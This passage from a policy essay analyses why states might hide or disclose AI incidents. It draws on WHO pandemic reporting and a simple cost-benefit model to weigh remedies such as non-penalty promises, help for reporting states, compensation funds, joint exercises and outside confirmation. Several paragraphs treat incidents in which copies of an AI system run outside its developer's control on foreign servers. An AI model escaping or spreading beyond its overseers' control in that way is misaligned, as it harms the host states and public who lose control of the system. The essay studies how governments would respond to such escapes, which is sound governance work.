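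An international organisation can also become too cautious after being criticised for overreacting. H1N1 turned out milder than many had feared, and in 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of causing unjustified scares. According to Worsnop, many experts thought the Ebola outbreak in West Africa four years later met the conditions for an emergency declaration weeks before the WHO made one. The earlier criticism may have contributed to the delay, along with worries about the affected countries' economies.

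An AI incident channel could fill up quickly if it carried every event like the 19 in the British tests. Suppose a duty officer receives 50 notices a year, of which two need urgent action. An officer who ignored them all would be right 96% of the time. The sender could instead reserve the emergency line for confirmed copies outside the developer's control and put everything else in a weekly summary. The line might then ring five times a year, and the officer would have good reason to answer it.

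The sender can also limit the damage from a mistaken warning by stating how sure it is and when it will confirm or withdraw the warning. If it said "60% likely" and withdrew the warning the next morning, it would lose less trust than if it had claimed certainty. It should send the withdrawal to everyone who received the warning, through the same channel.

### How well the remedies have worked

Governments could prepare several remedies before an incident. Some make disclosure cheaper or more useful, while others make silence riskier.

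| Remedy | Effect on the decision | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Promises not to penalise early reporters | Lowers C | About a quarter of states broke similar promises in 2009 and 2014, and all did in 2020 |
| Help for states that report | Raises B | Good for meningitis vaccine, poor for omicron vaccines |
| Compensation for harm abroad | Raises C, unless early reporters pay less | Rare and slow |
| Joint exercises | Raise B | Common, but governments often ignore the lessons |
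| Outside confirmation | Raises B if invited; raises p if the outsider can publish without consent | The WHO can publish, but has avoided shaming states |

A promise not to penalise early reporters would help if states kept it. Suppose C is 100, of which 40 comes from bans on the developer's products. With B at 20 and R at 60, the break-even chance of exposure is 50%. If the promise removes three-quarters of that 40, C falls to 70 and the break-even chance to about 38%. An official who puts the chance of exposure at 45% would then disclose, but would regret it if all the states broke the promise, as they did in 2020.

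States that broke their promises in the health emergencies faced almost no consequences. Worsnop notes that the WHO could have named them but did not in 2009 or 2014. The United States, the main target of the pork bans during the H1N1 outbreak, warned other countries to lift them but apparently never punished any that refused.

A narrower promise might last longer. A few states with large AI industries could agree not to ban a developer's products for 30 days after it gives a prompt warning, unless the products themselves were dangerous. Each state would have a reason to keep the promise, because its own developers might later need the same protection. The US and China could make such an agreement through their new channel. A country without AI developers has less reason to hold back, and its voters may want a ban.

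Helping states that report has a better record. The 1996 meningitis vaccine scheme had supplied nearly 30 million doses by 2014. Laxminarayan and colleagues found that reporting rose most outside the region where the disease is common, in countries that could most easily have hidden their outbreaks. The WHO's new reporting methods are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because they should have had more effect inside that region.

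The vaccine scheme also shows why such promises are easier to keep. International agencies supplied the vaccine through a standing arrangement, so a reporting country did not depend on other governments' goodwill during a crisis. Countries that share information without such an arrangement may get little in return. Indonesia demanded access to vaccines in exchange for samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, and southern Africa's experience with omicron suggests that this demand was reasonable.

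For AI, the help could be a team of engineers on call in each host state, and contracts that require cloud companies to search for copies when they receive a valid notice. Making all of this help conditional on disclosure would be hard, because a host state that finds copies on its territory will want to remove them anyway. The host state could still reserve some benefits for states that warn it, such as access to logs from seized servers and a joint investigation of who was behind the copies.

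Compensation rules need more care, because they can discourage disclosure. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, draws on vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents and environmental damage to suggest principles for cross-border AI harm. These include strict liability, under which victims need not prove fault, and funds that spread the cost among many contributors. Tran does not propose a specific scheme and regards rivalry between states as a major obstacle.

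Suppose a home state has to pay 50 once others know that its system caused damage. If B is 20, R is 60 and C is 100, this payment raises C to 150 and the break-even chance of exposure from 50% to 62%. If a state that warns promptly pays only 10, while one that hides the event still pays 50, C rises only to 110 and R rises to 100. The break-even chance then falls to 43%, so with a discount for early warning, compensation encourages disclosure instead of discouraging it.

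States have seldom paid such claims. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. A treaty made the launching state liable without proof of fault. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million. No such treaty bound the Soviet Union after Chernobyl, and it paid other countries nothing. A fund that developers paid into beforehand would be more dependable than a government's promise to pay after a disaster.

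Joint exercises can raise B by showing who has the power to disconnect a server and how long it takes. They also test whether a foreign duty officer would understand the notice. The International Atomic Energy Agency holds large exercises every few years, and in 2025 more than 75 countries practised responding to a simulated accident at a Romanian nuclear plant. But exercises help only if governments act on the results. A British exercise in 2016 showed that the country was not ready for a severe influenza pandemic, and many of the weaknesses remained when COVID-19 arrived.

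Outside confirmation addresses disbelief most directly. If the home state invites the host states' trusted specialists to examine the evidence, those states may act sooner, which raises B. The specialists can also expose a false alarm early. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in Poland, and early reports blamed Russia. Within a day, Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. NATO's surveillance data helped them reach that view before anyone retaliated.

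An outsider that can publish without the home state's consent raises p, as the WHO's new powers did, but may also raise C. In Ge's model, isolated countries faced no bans before the reform because they hid their outbreaks, but afterwards they faced strong bans and received only limited help. An AI monitor with the same power would therefore need to publish advice on proportionate responses with its findings, and host states would need a reason to follow it. For a rival, the most convincing outsider might be its own engineer, working beside the home state's team on a server in a third country.
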